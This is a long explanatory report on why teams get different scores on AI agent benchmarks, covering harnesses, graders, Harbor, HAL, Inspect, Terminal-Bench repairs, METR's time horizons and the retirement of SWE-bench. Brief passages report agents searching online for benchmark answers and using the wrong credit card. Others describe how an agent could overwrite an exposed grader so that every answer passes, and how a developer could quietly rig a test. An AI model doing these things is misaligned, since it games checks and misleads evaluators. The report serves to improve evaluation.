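The first bracket compares two graders on the same patches, so its 1 point comes from the grading, which includes the containers the tests run in. The second compares two sets of patches under the same grader, so its 5 points come from something that happened before grading.

Regrading can't repair a fault that changed what the model did. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. For the first problem, the fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers, and it found that five model configurations had solved the problem. The second problem was worded incorrectly, so the models had answered the wrong question, and Epoch AI had to rerun it on every model that had scored over 10%.

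The second team now runs version 2.3 of the company's harness but keeps its own containers, grader and model access. Any reliable change in the score comes from the harness. If the average rises from 64% to 68%, the harness accounts for about 4 points of the remaining 5-point gap.

Rerunning only the problems that the team failed and the company solved saves money, but it makes almost any change look like an improvement. In the earlier worked example, two single runs of the same agent would disagree on about 100 problems, 50 in each direction. If a team reran the 50 it had failed and changed nothing, it would solve about 25 of them. A team that tests a subset should therefore run both harnesses again on those problems and compare the new results.

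The comparison should also include the tokens each harness used, because harnesses can differ in ways the scores don't show. When testers in the Network's third exercise removed the agents' Python tool, the agents ran Python through the command line instead. Success rates fell only slightly, but Seah and colleagues report that token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. With a tight token budget, the same change could have lowered the scores much more.

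The last step is to change only the route to the model, keeping the harness, containers and grader fixed. If the model has open weights, the team can switch hosts or run a local copy. Epoch AI switched hosts when it wanted to test DeepSeek-V3.2 on private problems through Fireworks. On public benchmarks, the model did as well on Fireworks as on DeepSeek's own service, so the host did not seem to worsen the answers. However, Fireworks returned many errors, and Epoch AI had to retry a random sample of 100 problems until they all finished.

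With a closed model, the second team needs the company's help. The company can run the team's harness through its internal endpoint or give the team temporary access to that endpoint. A change in the score would point to the model version, the serving settings or the safeguards, but would not show which was responsible. This test would have been the most informative one for o3.

In the invented example, only 1 point of the gap remains at this stage. Two five-run averages ordinarily differ by about that much by chance, so the exchange is probably not worth the trouble. If the remaining gap were larger, the teams should run both harnesses through both endpoints, because a harness may help more with one endpoint than with the other. If it does, no single number describes the harness's effect, and the teams should publish the score for each combination.

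## Building a testing environment that many teams can share

The company and the second team traced most of their 6-point gap by exchanging graders and harnesses one at a time. They would have had fewer differences to trace if both had started with the same materials. A shared testbed provides these materials in named versions that any team can use: tasks, test environments, graders and an evaluation framework to run them.

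### What teams share and what they still decide

Even on a shared testbed, each team has to make some choices of its own.

| Part | What all teams share | What each team decides or supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Task format | One layout for the instructions, files, tests and limits of every task | Which tasks to run |
| Environment images | Finished containers with the same files and software | Any changes its own machines require |
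| Agent interface | The way to start an agent and collect its answer | The model, the harness and their settings |
| Grader | The code that scores each answer | How to treat suspected cheating |
| Logs | One format for commands, outputs, scores and token counts | How much to publish, and who reads it |
| Version names | Labels for exact states of the tasks and the framework | Which version to run |
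| Place of execution | The memory, processors and time for each task | The computers or cloud service |

The agent interface lets a team replace the harness without changing the tasks or the grader. This makes it much easier to measure how much of a gap in results comes from the harness.

The grader should run somewhere the agent can't reach. Shi and colleagues, who ported more than 80 benchmarks to the evaluation framework Harbor, warn that if the grader runs in the agent's own container, the agent can overwrite software the grader depends on and make every answer pass. Running the reference solutions usually doesn't reveal this weakness, because they tend to bypass the part of the grader an agent would attack.

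Teams with the same logs also need the same rule for repeating failed attempts. Shi's team repeated an attempt if the model's provider had an outage or the container did not start, but not if the agent ran out of time, refused the task or filled its context window. A team that also repeated the timeouts would probably get a higher score from the same testbed.

A shared testing environment can't control which model runs behind an endpoint. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the host Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 endpoint to an updated model on the day the update came out, without changing the endpoint's name.

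### Harbor's task format and adapters

Harbor began as the software for running Terminal-Bench. It divides every task into an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. The solution is the reference answer, such as the original programmers' patch in SWE-bench Verified, and the agent never sees it.

Without a common format, someone has to connect every agent to every benchmark separately, which takes up to *m* × *n* pieces of software for *m* benchmarks and *n* agents. With Harbor, each benchmark needs one adapter (a program that converts its tasks to the common format) and each agent needs one connection, so the total is *m* + *n*. In May 2026 Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting 22 agents to 80 benchmarks takes 102 pieces of software with Harbor, instead of up to 1,760. Labor falls by less than the number of pieces does, because a good adapter can take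 a lot of work.

SpreadsheetBench is a set of 400 tasks in which an agent edits Excel workbooks. Its original grader recalculated the workbooks with software that runs only on Windows. The adapter for the shared environment instead uses LibreOffice, which also runs on Linux. Its developers corrected 11 errors in the grading code, then checked that all 400 reference solutions passed. Each adapter also goes through an automated review, a review by one to three trained people and final approval by the team's lead.

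Porting a benchmark can change what it measures. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a set of difficult questions for models that answer directly, but in Harbor an agent can write files and run programs before it answers. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, agents that could write code scored much higher than models that answered directly. A Harbor score on such a benchmark is therefore not comparable with a published score from a model without tools.

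Teams can run Harbor on their own machines or on a cloud service. Shi's team ran most tasks on Daytona, a cloud service, with at most 4 processors, 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of storage per task. It moved tasks that needed more to its own containers, and tasks that needed graphics processors to another service. A team that moves a task should still keep the task's memory and time limits.

The team used one fixed version of Harbor's code for its large evaluation of eight models, which cost more than $300,000 in computing. It published the records of almost 794,000 attempts, each with a checksum, so anyone can recalculate the published averages or look for faults without paying to run the attempts again. The records include some repeated attempts that the published averages leave out, so anyone recalculating an average has to exclude them too.

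### How a parity experiment works

A parity experiment tests whether a port gives the same scores as the original benchmark. Shi and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. *Find an agent that can run on both versions.* If the original benchmark has its own agent, the developers connect that agent to Harbor. If the benchmark has no agent, they add one to a copy of the original.
2. *Match the settings.* Both versions get the same model, tools, prompt template, sampling settings and execution settings.
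3. *Choose the tasks.* The developers use the whole benchmark if they can afford to. Otherwise they use a random sample balanced by difficulty or subject, an official short version, or a hand-picked set. They record which tasks they used.
4. *Run each version several times.* The default is three runs.
5. *Calculate the average and its standard error.* The standard error is *s*/√*k*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *k* is the number of runs.
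6. *Compare the averages.* The port passes if they agree "within a margin consistent with their standard errors". If it fails, the developers look for the cause and repeat the experiment. They document any difference they can't remove.

On SWE-bench Pro, the developers ran GPT-5 mini in Codex six times each on the original and the port, using a random 100 of the 731 tasks. The model averaged 35.7% on the original, with a standard error of 0.6 points, and 36.3% on the port, with a standard error of 1.0 points.

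1. The difference is 36.3 − 35.7 = 0.6 points.
2. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²) = 1.17 points.
3. For two sets of six runs, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.81, and 1.81 × 1.17 = 2.1.
4. The interval therefore runs from −1.5 to +2.7 points.

The difference is only half its standard error, so the port passes. It would also pass the equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, but with a margin of 2 points the test would be inconclusive. The result covers only the 100 sampled tasks, so a fault in one of the other 631 would have gone undetected.

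Harbor's rule has no fixed margin, so noisy results make it easier to pass. On FrontierCS, a coding benchmark, the original averaged 68.9% and the port 53.4%, based on three runs of only ten tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so the 15.5-point gap could be due to chance. The 90% interval for the port's score minus the original's runs from about −48 to +17 points. Shi's team lists this experiment as complete, but the data can't rule out a very large difference between the versions.

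Matching scores can also be uninformative. On SWE-smith, another set of programming problems, Claude 3 Haiku solved none of 100 tasks in either version. A port that rejected every patch would have produced the same score. Parity experiments often use small, cheap models, which may never reach the steps where two versions differ. A team that plans to test a strong model should repeat at least part of the experiment with a model of similar strength.

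For some benchmarks, including SWE-smith, one experiment compared the original with an earlier port to Terminal-Bench's format, and another compared that port with Harbor's. Differences too small to notice in either comparison can add up to a larger difference between the original and Harbor's port.

The second team could use Harbor to check the company's 70%. On 499 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini scored 56.3% in the original version and averaged 54.5% in Harbor. (The remaining problem needed more hardware than Daytona offered.) The 1.8-point gap could be due to chance, especially since the 56.3% seems to be a single result from the public leaderboard. But the gap is more than half of the company's 3-point margin, and three runs are too few to show that the versions agree that closely. The team would learn more by first running the company's agent several times in each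 version.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), developed at Princeton University, combines a public table of results with an evaluation framework that Kapoor and colleagues call the "HAL harness". An agent's developer has to provide one Python function, "run", that takes a set of tasks and returns an answer to each. HAL prepares the environment, starts the agent, enforces time limits and sends the answers to the benchmark's own grader. The benchmark needs no code specific to the agent, so the same agent can run on several benchmarks.

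HAL also records every call to a model, with its token count and cost. A developer can test an agent on a laptop or in a container, then run the full evaluation on hundreds of cloud machines at once. Kapoor's team estimates that this cut evaluation time from weeks to hours, and that setting up a benchmark, which used to take one person up to a week, now takes hours.

The team's October 2025 study covered nine models and nine benchmarks, and its 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness.

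The study's main findings were about cost, reasoning effort and behavior:

- On only one of the nine benchmarks was the most expensive run among those with the best accuracy for their cost.
- In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave the same accuracy or a lower one.
- On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and another cost $171. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points.
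- Some agents searched for the benchmark's answers online, and some used the wrong credit card when booking a flight.

Most of these results come from single runs because repeating them would have cost too much, so the finding about reasoning effort is weaker than it looks. If reasoning effort made no difference, a higher setting would still fail to improve the score in about half of the comparisons by chance, and in more than half if some scores were tied. The lack of improvement in 21 of the 36 comparisons suggests that extra effort brought no consistent benefit, but it doesn't show that extra effort did harm. The ninefold difference in cost is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

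The transcripts also helped explain failures. Kapoor's team had GPT-5 search them for particular behaviors in three of the benchmarks. It found obstacles in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in 40% to 56% of failed attempts, depending on the benchmark. People checked samples of the model's reports on other behaviors and agreed with 87% to 100% of them. The checks did not measure how many cases the model missed. An obstacle may not have caused the failure, since agents sometimes ran into one and still succeeded.

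Other groups can propose benchmarks for HAL, but its maintainers check each benchmark's quality before including it. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), the maintainers accepted ReplicatorBench, which tests whether agents can replicate studies in the social and behavioral sciences.

### Inspect and Epoch AI's public logs

Harbor and HAL build on earlier frameworks for testing models that only answer questions. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness gave researchers common software for running many benchmarks. HELM standardized prompts and records, and scored models on qualities such as fairness and efficiency as well as accuracy. Neither had to manage what an agent does to a computer over hundreds of steps.

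Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, handles both kinds of test. It can run agents in isolated environments and has a viewer that shows what happened in each attempt. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains benchmarks that outside contributors have written for Inspect.

Epoch AI uses Inspect for its own tests and publishes many of the logs. Its *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) announced that readers could see the prompt, the model's response and the score for each question. Readers can use such logs to explain results that look impossible. For example, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. Epoch AI explains that models this far below chance had failed to write their answers in the required format, so the grader gave them no points.

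Epoch AI withholds its logs for MATH Level 5 because of copyright, and its FrontierMath logs show only the ten public questions. Readers have to pass a test that blocks bots to see the logs, which reduces the risk that the questions end up in training data. Epoch AI also publishes code that is very close to what it ran but may not be identical. It records the exact version and has said since February 2025 that it plans to publish it.

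When two teams get different results, they can't determine why if only one has published its logs. Anthropic reported that the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed, but it could not identify the cause because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

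### When every team runs the same mistake

A shared testbed removes many accidental differences between teams, but also some of the disagreements that would have exposed an error. In the 2024 government pilot, Singapore's score was lower than the other two, which led to the discovery of its faulty answer-extraction rule and token limit. If all three institutes had used that setup, their scores would probably have agreed, and all of them would have been too low.

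Three of Harbor's ports show how an error can survive a parity experiment:

| Benchmark | Original score | Port's score | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 20.55% | 20.55% | The official grader gives zero on nine tasks, even for the correct answer |
| GAIA2 (working in simulated apps) | 6.0% | 6.0% | On the four tasks that people reviewed, the port never triggers the events that the grader waits for |
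| MMAU (understanding audio) | 56.6% | 56.6% | Agents receive a written transcript instead of the sound |

On SWT-Bench, the fault was in the original. Running the reference solutions revealed it, while the matching scores gave no sign of it.

On GAIA2 and MMAU, the reference solutions passed as well. Reviewers found the faults when they examined individual tasks and agents' transcripts. In one GAIA2 attempt, an agent worked for 36 hours and 270 steps without receiving any notifications. The parity experiment had used the benchmark's own agent, which connects to the simulated apps differently, so it may never have encountered this fault.

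The likely explanation for MMAU is that both versions in the experiment used transcripts. Harbor's procedure allows developers to change the input if they make the same change to both versions. A match then shows that the port agrees with the altered original. A model can't recognize a speaker's emotion from a transcript that leaves it out, so every team that used this port would have had the same problem.

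Official code can spread errors too. Kapoor's team tested models on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with an agent from the benchmark's own repository. The agent showed each model some worked examples. After spending about $1,000, the team discovered by analyzing the transcripts that these examples included tasks from the test, and it excluded all the results. Another team could have reproduced the inflated scores by downloading the same agent.

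Sharing also helps people find errors, because with more users, someone is more likely to notice a fault, and one correction can help all of them. The developers of Harbor's adapter for DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, had to correct 11 errors in the official grading script before the benchmark's own answers got full marks. They found the errors because they had to make someone else's benchmark work in a new system, which is partly like writing a second implementation.

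### Why a second implementation is worth the cost

Independently written code can make a check more informative. Suppose a newly written grader has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If two teams both use it, they will agree whether or not it is faulty, so their agreement leaves the chance of a fault at 10%.

Now suppose each team writes its own grader. Each grader has a 10% chance of being faulty, and two faulty graders happen to give the same wrong score one time in ten. A faulty grader and a sound one always give different scores.

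1. The chance that both graders are sound, and so agree, is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.
2. The chance that both are faulty and still agree is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.
3. If the teams agree, the chance that their shared result is wrong is 0.1/(81 + 0.1), or about 1 in 800.

In the remaining 19% of cases, the teams disagree and have to find out why. This takes time, but each disagreement means at least one grader is faulty, and a shared grader would have hidden the problem.

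The figure of 1 in 800 depends on the teams making their mistakes independently. If there is also a 3% chance that both misread the benchmark's instructions in the same way, the chance that they share an error when their results agree rises to almost 4%. Two programmers working from the same ambiguous description may well make the same mistake, as may two language models if both teams use AI to write the code.

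New code also can't correct a bad task. Shi's reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest tasks they considered, from more than 30 benchmarks, because the tasks were broken. If a reference answer is wrong, two independent graders will both mark the correct answer wrong. Teams can find such errors only by having people examine the tasks or by testing the same skill with new tasks.

The second team doesn't have to rebuild everything. It could reproduce the 70% with the company's materials, then write its own software to run the tests and read their results, and apply that software to the company's 2,500 saved patches. If the scores match, a fault in the original grading software becomes much less likely. The team could then rebuild a sample of the containers and run its own harness on those problems. A complete second implementation makes more sense for a benchmark that many companies and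 regulators rely on, since one undetected fault could affect all their decisions.

### The evidence that is still missing

There is good evidence that shared testbeds save work and make attempts easier to inspect, but there seems to be no direct evidence that they reduce disagreement between teams. A parity experiment compares two versions of a benchmark under matched settings, not the scores that separate teams obtain. The HAL study doesn't measure disagreement between teams either, because a single team, Kapoor's, ran it.

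Existing results help little because teams rarely test the same combinations of model and harness. Shi and colleagues looked for public results to compare with their own on 54 benchmarks. They found only 16 where the public results overlapped at all with the models and harnesses they had tested.

Researchers could test the effect of a shared testbed directly by giving 20 teams the same capability claim to check. A randomly chosen half would use the testbed, and the rest would build their own setups from the written specification. The researchers would then compare how widely scores varied within each group. They would also give every team a set of patches that experts had already judged, because a group could agree closely and still be wrong.

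## Keeping a shared environment stable while repairing it

Teams can compare scores from a shared testbed only if it stays the same, but its maintainers also have to correct the faults that people find in it, such as broken graders, leaked answers and tasks that have become too easy. Freezing the testbed leaves these faults in, but after a repair, a November score may be higher than one from March only because the test has changed.

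Even a frozen testbed can change. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with finished container images, but the agents it tests can use the internet. Within months, 12 of its 89 tasks had changed because they relied on packages, services or web pages that third parties had altered. Buchanan and colleagues call this drift.

### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Before the release, the maintainers had reviewed the tasks by hand, checked them with language models and tried to cheat on them. Users still filed more than 50 reports of defects. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents gather the reports, task files and earlier attempts, diagnose each task and propose a repair. The maintainers then decided which repairs to accept. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and released the repaired set as version 2.1 in May 2026. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect:

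- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed.
- 12 tasks had drifted.
- Eight had an unsuitable environment, such as too little memory for a correct solution.

The AI agents helped with sorting but could not replace the maintainers. Their reported accuracy implies that they found 20 of the 28 defective tasks and also flagged 15 tasks that the maintainers left alone. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because the agents had helped to compile the list of 28.

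Buchanan's team then ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. The average pass rate rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change. Across all 89 tasks, the net gain was about 4 points.

Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most from the repairs, 12.1 points, while the two weakest combinations lost points. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so the repairs mostly helped agents strong enough to solve them.

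Repairs can also remove credit that agents did not earn. On a task called overfull-hbox, a fault had left the grader with nothing to compare answers against, so it accepted wrong ones. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

Two teams may repair the same fault differently. The Chinese developer Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. When an instruction and a test disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to state what the test checked. The maintainers of 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because a more detailed instruction can give away part of the answer. If a report gives only the name "Terminal-Bench 2.0", its results could come from either the original or Z.ai's corrected version.

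### Claims about level and claims about order

The order of the 19 combinations hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of combinations and *d* is the number of places each one moved. The result was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 combinations, 0.958 is what the formula gives if 12 of them move two places and the other seven stay where they are. The largest actual move was three places.

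A ranking such as "GPT-5.5 is better at these tasks than Gemma 4 31B" will therefore usually still hold after a repair. This is partly because the models in the study ranged from small open-weight ones to the leading commercial ones, and a repair that changes scores by a few points can't close a gap that wide. The correlation is much weaker evidence about agents with similar scores. If one agent leads another by 3 points on version 2.0, a repair that adds 12 points to one score and lowers others can easily reverse their order.

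A claim about an absolute score, such as "this agent solves 60% of the tasks", holds only for the version of the environment on which it was measured. A second team that gets 66% on version 2.1 has not shown that the original 60% on version 2.0 was too low. The team has to run version 2.0, faults included, to check the original figure. Maintainers can make this possible by keeping old versions available under their own names, even after they recommend a newer one.

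### Why the hardest tasks are so often broken

The share of broken tasks is especially important among a benchmark's hardest tasks. To build Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most 6 of 18 attempts. An AI reviewer cut these to 307, which 14 people then examined. They found that about a third of the hardest candidates were broken.

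The faults were often easy to understand once somebody looked. One task in SWE-bench Pro required particular labels and log messages that were not in the instructions. A database task had a reference answer based on a faulty distance formula, so the grader penalized agents that used the correct one. Another task's result depended on the year the test ran.

Selecting the tasks that models fail raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 50 of which reject every correct answer. If current models fail 100 of the sound tasks, 150 tasks are unsolved, and a third of them are broken. When better models fail only 25 of the sound tasks, 75 tasks are unsolved, and two thirds of them are broken, although no new faults have appeared. A benchmark that is good enough to compare weak models can therefore become misleading as models improve.

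Shi's team chose 100 tasks and repeatedly audited, repaired and reran them. It dropped the tasks that stayed broken or became too easy once repaired, which left 82.

### Version numbers that tell users what to redo

Terminal-Bench 3.0, a new set of 74 tasks, was released in July 2026. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* reports that version 4.0 followed in August as a revision of the same set. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that every recent model always solved, two that models refused, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They gave every task a time limit of eight hours, after using Anthropic's method for calibrating resources.

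According to Terminal-Bench's announcement, this version was numbered 4.0 rather than 3.1 because each digit now indicates what users should do with old results. The repairs in version 2.1 predate this rule but include an example of each kind.

| Digit that changes | What the maintainers changed | What to do with old results | Example | Pass rate in 2.0 and 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Tasks, instructions, tools or resources | Rerun the agent | crack-7z-hash: more time and memory | 75.0%, 86.7% |
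| Second | The grader | Regrade the stored outputs | polyglot-c-py: new tests | 5.0%, 80.0% |
| Third | Documentation, the reference solution or the pinning of a dependency | Reuse the scores | rstan-to-pystan: new reference solution | 58.3%, 58.3% |

In crack-7z-hash, an agent that ran out of time left its work unfinished. That work doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded with a longer limit, so the team has to rerun it. Reruns can be expensive. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, which Snorkel AI says cost about $9,600.

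The repair to polyglot-c-py changed only the tests, so agents' earlier files were still valid attempts at the task and could be regraded. Suppose an agent had made 20 attempts and one had passed the old tests. If 16 of the same files pass the new tests, the agent's pass rate on the task rises from 5% to 80% without any new calls to the model.

The maintainers repaired the reference solution for the rstan-to-pystan task. Agents never see that solution, and the tests did not change, so scores from before the repair are still valid.

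Maintainers have to judge a repair by its effect, not by which file they edited. Buchanan and colleagues list the overfull-hbox repair as a change to the reference solution alone, yet it changed which answers the grader accepted, so reusing the old scores for that task would have been a mistake. Similarly, pinning a dependency to the version that earlier agents used is harmless, but pinning it to a different version changes the task.

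The new version numbers also mean something different from the old ones. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resource limits, so the current rule would have required a new first digit. Because 4.0 removed tasks that every recent model solved, an agent's score can fall with no loss of ability. An agent that solved 25 of 74 tasks scored 33.8%. With two of those 25 tasks removed, its score is 23 of 72, or 31.9%.

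### Regrading requires saved outputs

Terminal-Bench 3.0 made regrading practical by running the agent and the grader in separate containers. When an attempt ends, the evaluation framework copies the agent's files out of its container, stores them and passes them to the grader's container. The 3.0 announcement lists database copies, trained models, mathematical proofs and whole virtual machines among the stored files.

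Harbor's *Regrade* describes how the framework starts a new grader with the stored files and logs, without rerunning the agent or altering the original record. Regrading works only if somebody saved everything the new grader needs. Suppose the agent's task is to set up a web server, and the old grader checked only a configuration file. If the new grader must send the server a request, the saved configuration file is not enough, because Harbor copies files between containers but not running programs. The team would have to run the agent again, or store a fuller copy of the machine next time.

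The company in the running example doesn't have this problem, because its agent's output is only a patch. If the maintainers of SWE-bench Verified corrected a test, anyone could use it to rescore the 2,500 published patches instead of paying about $5,250 for new attempts.

### METR's change of tasks and framework

METR made both kinds of change at once when it revised its time-horizon estimates in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a move from Vivaria, an evaluation framework METR had built, to Inspect. METR also added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

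It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the earlier version. The comparison gives old and new time horizons for seven of them:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
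| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The models' ranking stayed the same, as it mostly did in Terminal-Bench, but their estimated horizons changed a lot. For models since 2023, the estimated time for the horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131, because older models moved down and newer ones moved up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A claim about a trend can therefore depend on which version of the tasks was used, even when the ranking stays the same.

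METR ran five models on the original tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect to find out how much the framework mattered. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because of its prompts and tools. METR concludes that the framework caused a relatively small share of the overall change.

The results for o3 show why it is hard to give that share as a single number. On the old tasks, its measured time horizon was 16 minutes shorter in Inspect, the new framework, than in Vivaria (78 minutes versus 94). On the new tasks, it was 3 minutes longer in Inspect (119 minutes versus 116). All four estimates have wide margins of error, so chance may explain why the two comparisons differ.

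Estimates can also change when the tasks and runs stay the same. METR (2026) later corrected an error in the statistical model that turns results into time horizons, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR didn't need to rerun any agents because it still had the results for each task.

### Linking two versions

Linking means estimating what an old score would have been on a new version. The usual procedure is to run the same agents on both versions and look for a stable relationship:

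1. Choose agents that cover the whole range of ability, and run each on both versions under the same conditions.
2. Plot each agent's new score against its old one and fit a line.
3. Use the line to convert the score of an agent that has run only on the old version.
4. Report the result as an estimate, with a margin based on how far the other agents fall from the line.

For Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues' line is

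score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

with both scores in percent. An agent that scored 50% on version 2.0 would get an estimated 2.1 + 52 = 54.1% on 2.1. But Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line, so this estimate could be badly wrong for a particular agent. The line also breaks down near the top of the scale, where it would turn a perfect score into 106.1%.

If both teams have published results for each task, their scores can be compared more directly. The repairs left 61 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks unchanged, so a team can recalculate an old score on those 61 and compare it with a new agent's score on the same tasks. This requires no line and no access to the old model, but it uses fewer tasks, and probably easier ones, since most of the repaired tasks were hard. The time limits and the rest of the setup must also match.

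Linking is most useful when the old model is no longer available, but by then that model can't be run on both versions. METR left some models out of the new estimates because their providers had withdrawn them, and left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because running them would have required major changes to the harness. For the long-term trend, it combined the old estimates for those three GPT models with the new estimates for later models and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before.

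That agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the joined trend combines old and new estimates as if they were on the same scale, even though both GPT-4 estimates had fallen by more than a third. Without new runs, nobody knows whether the estimates for the three older models would have fallen too.

It is best to link versions while the models needed for the comparison are still available. METR ran an early GPT-4 model and o1-preview on the new tasks in the old framework before their provider withdrew them. Maintainers could also include a few open-weight models each time they link versions, since they could run those models again on the next version.

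### Retiring SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Issuing a new version of the same tasks can't repair every fault. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems and keeping 500. On February 23, 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three.

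OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems it found are still 16% of the full 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. The two may have used different standards for what counts as a flawed problem.

The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

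Maintainers can correct a faulty test, but they can't remove the answer from models that have already learned it. Faulty tests and memorized answers also make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where an equally capable model fails.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew that advice five months later, in an audit that *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates to July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but it did not review the unflagged tasks in the same detail, so there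 may be more broken tasks.

Leading models' scores on those 731 tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, but there are too few of these to account for all the passes. The model may have guessed some of the unstated requirements or memorized the answers.

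Epoch AI has not retired the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results on the 484 problems that work on its machines. That is reasonable for checking old claims such as the company's 70%, because retiring a benchmark does not change its problems or tests. But the score is now weaker evidence that the agent can fix unfamiliar bugs.

Ganhotra's main criticism is that OpenAI published its audit results without saying which label each task received. Outsiders therefore can't check the judgments or recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone. The Terminal-Bench maintainers, by contrast, published every repair. Ganhotra proposes that each leaderboard include such a record and a second score for any subset known to be cleaner. For SWE-bench Pro, a list of the broken tasks would let anyone with item-level results calculate that second score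 without running a model.

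## Checking claims about models or tests that are not public

Models can memorize public benchmarks, so many newer benchmarks use secret questions. Developers also sometimes announce results from models they have not released. Suppose the company now says that an unreleased model solves 78% of problems like those in SWE-bench Verified, and the second team has written 500 new problems to test this. The team doesn't want to send its problems to the company, which could train on them, and the company doesn't want to hand over the model.

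### The two-sided secrecy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private and *R* the information that it requires from the other side, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. The problem exists when both of these sets have something in them:

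*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ (what the owner hides and the evaluator needs)

*P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ (what the evaluator hides and the owner needs)

The company wants to hide the model's weights, architecture and training data, but the team needs to know exactly which version it is testing, and for some tests it needs a version without safeguards. The team also wants to hide its questions and scoring method from the company. The company wants assurance that the team is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch what the team sends, even though the company has no direct need to read the questions.

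Evaluators usually reach unreleased models through an endpoint that the developer runs, so the developer could record every question. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators may be unable to verify this. They compare the danger with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars used signs such as steering wheel position to recognize an emissions test and change how they ran. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model, so it wouldn't need to detect the test.

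### Running a test that neither side can see

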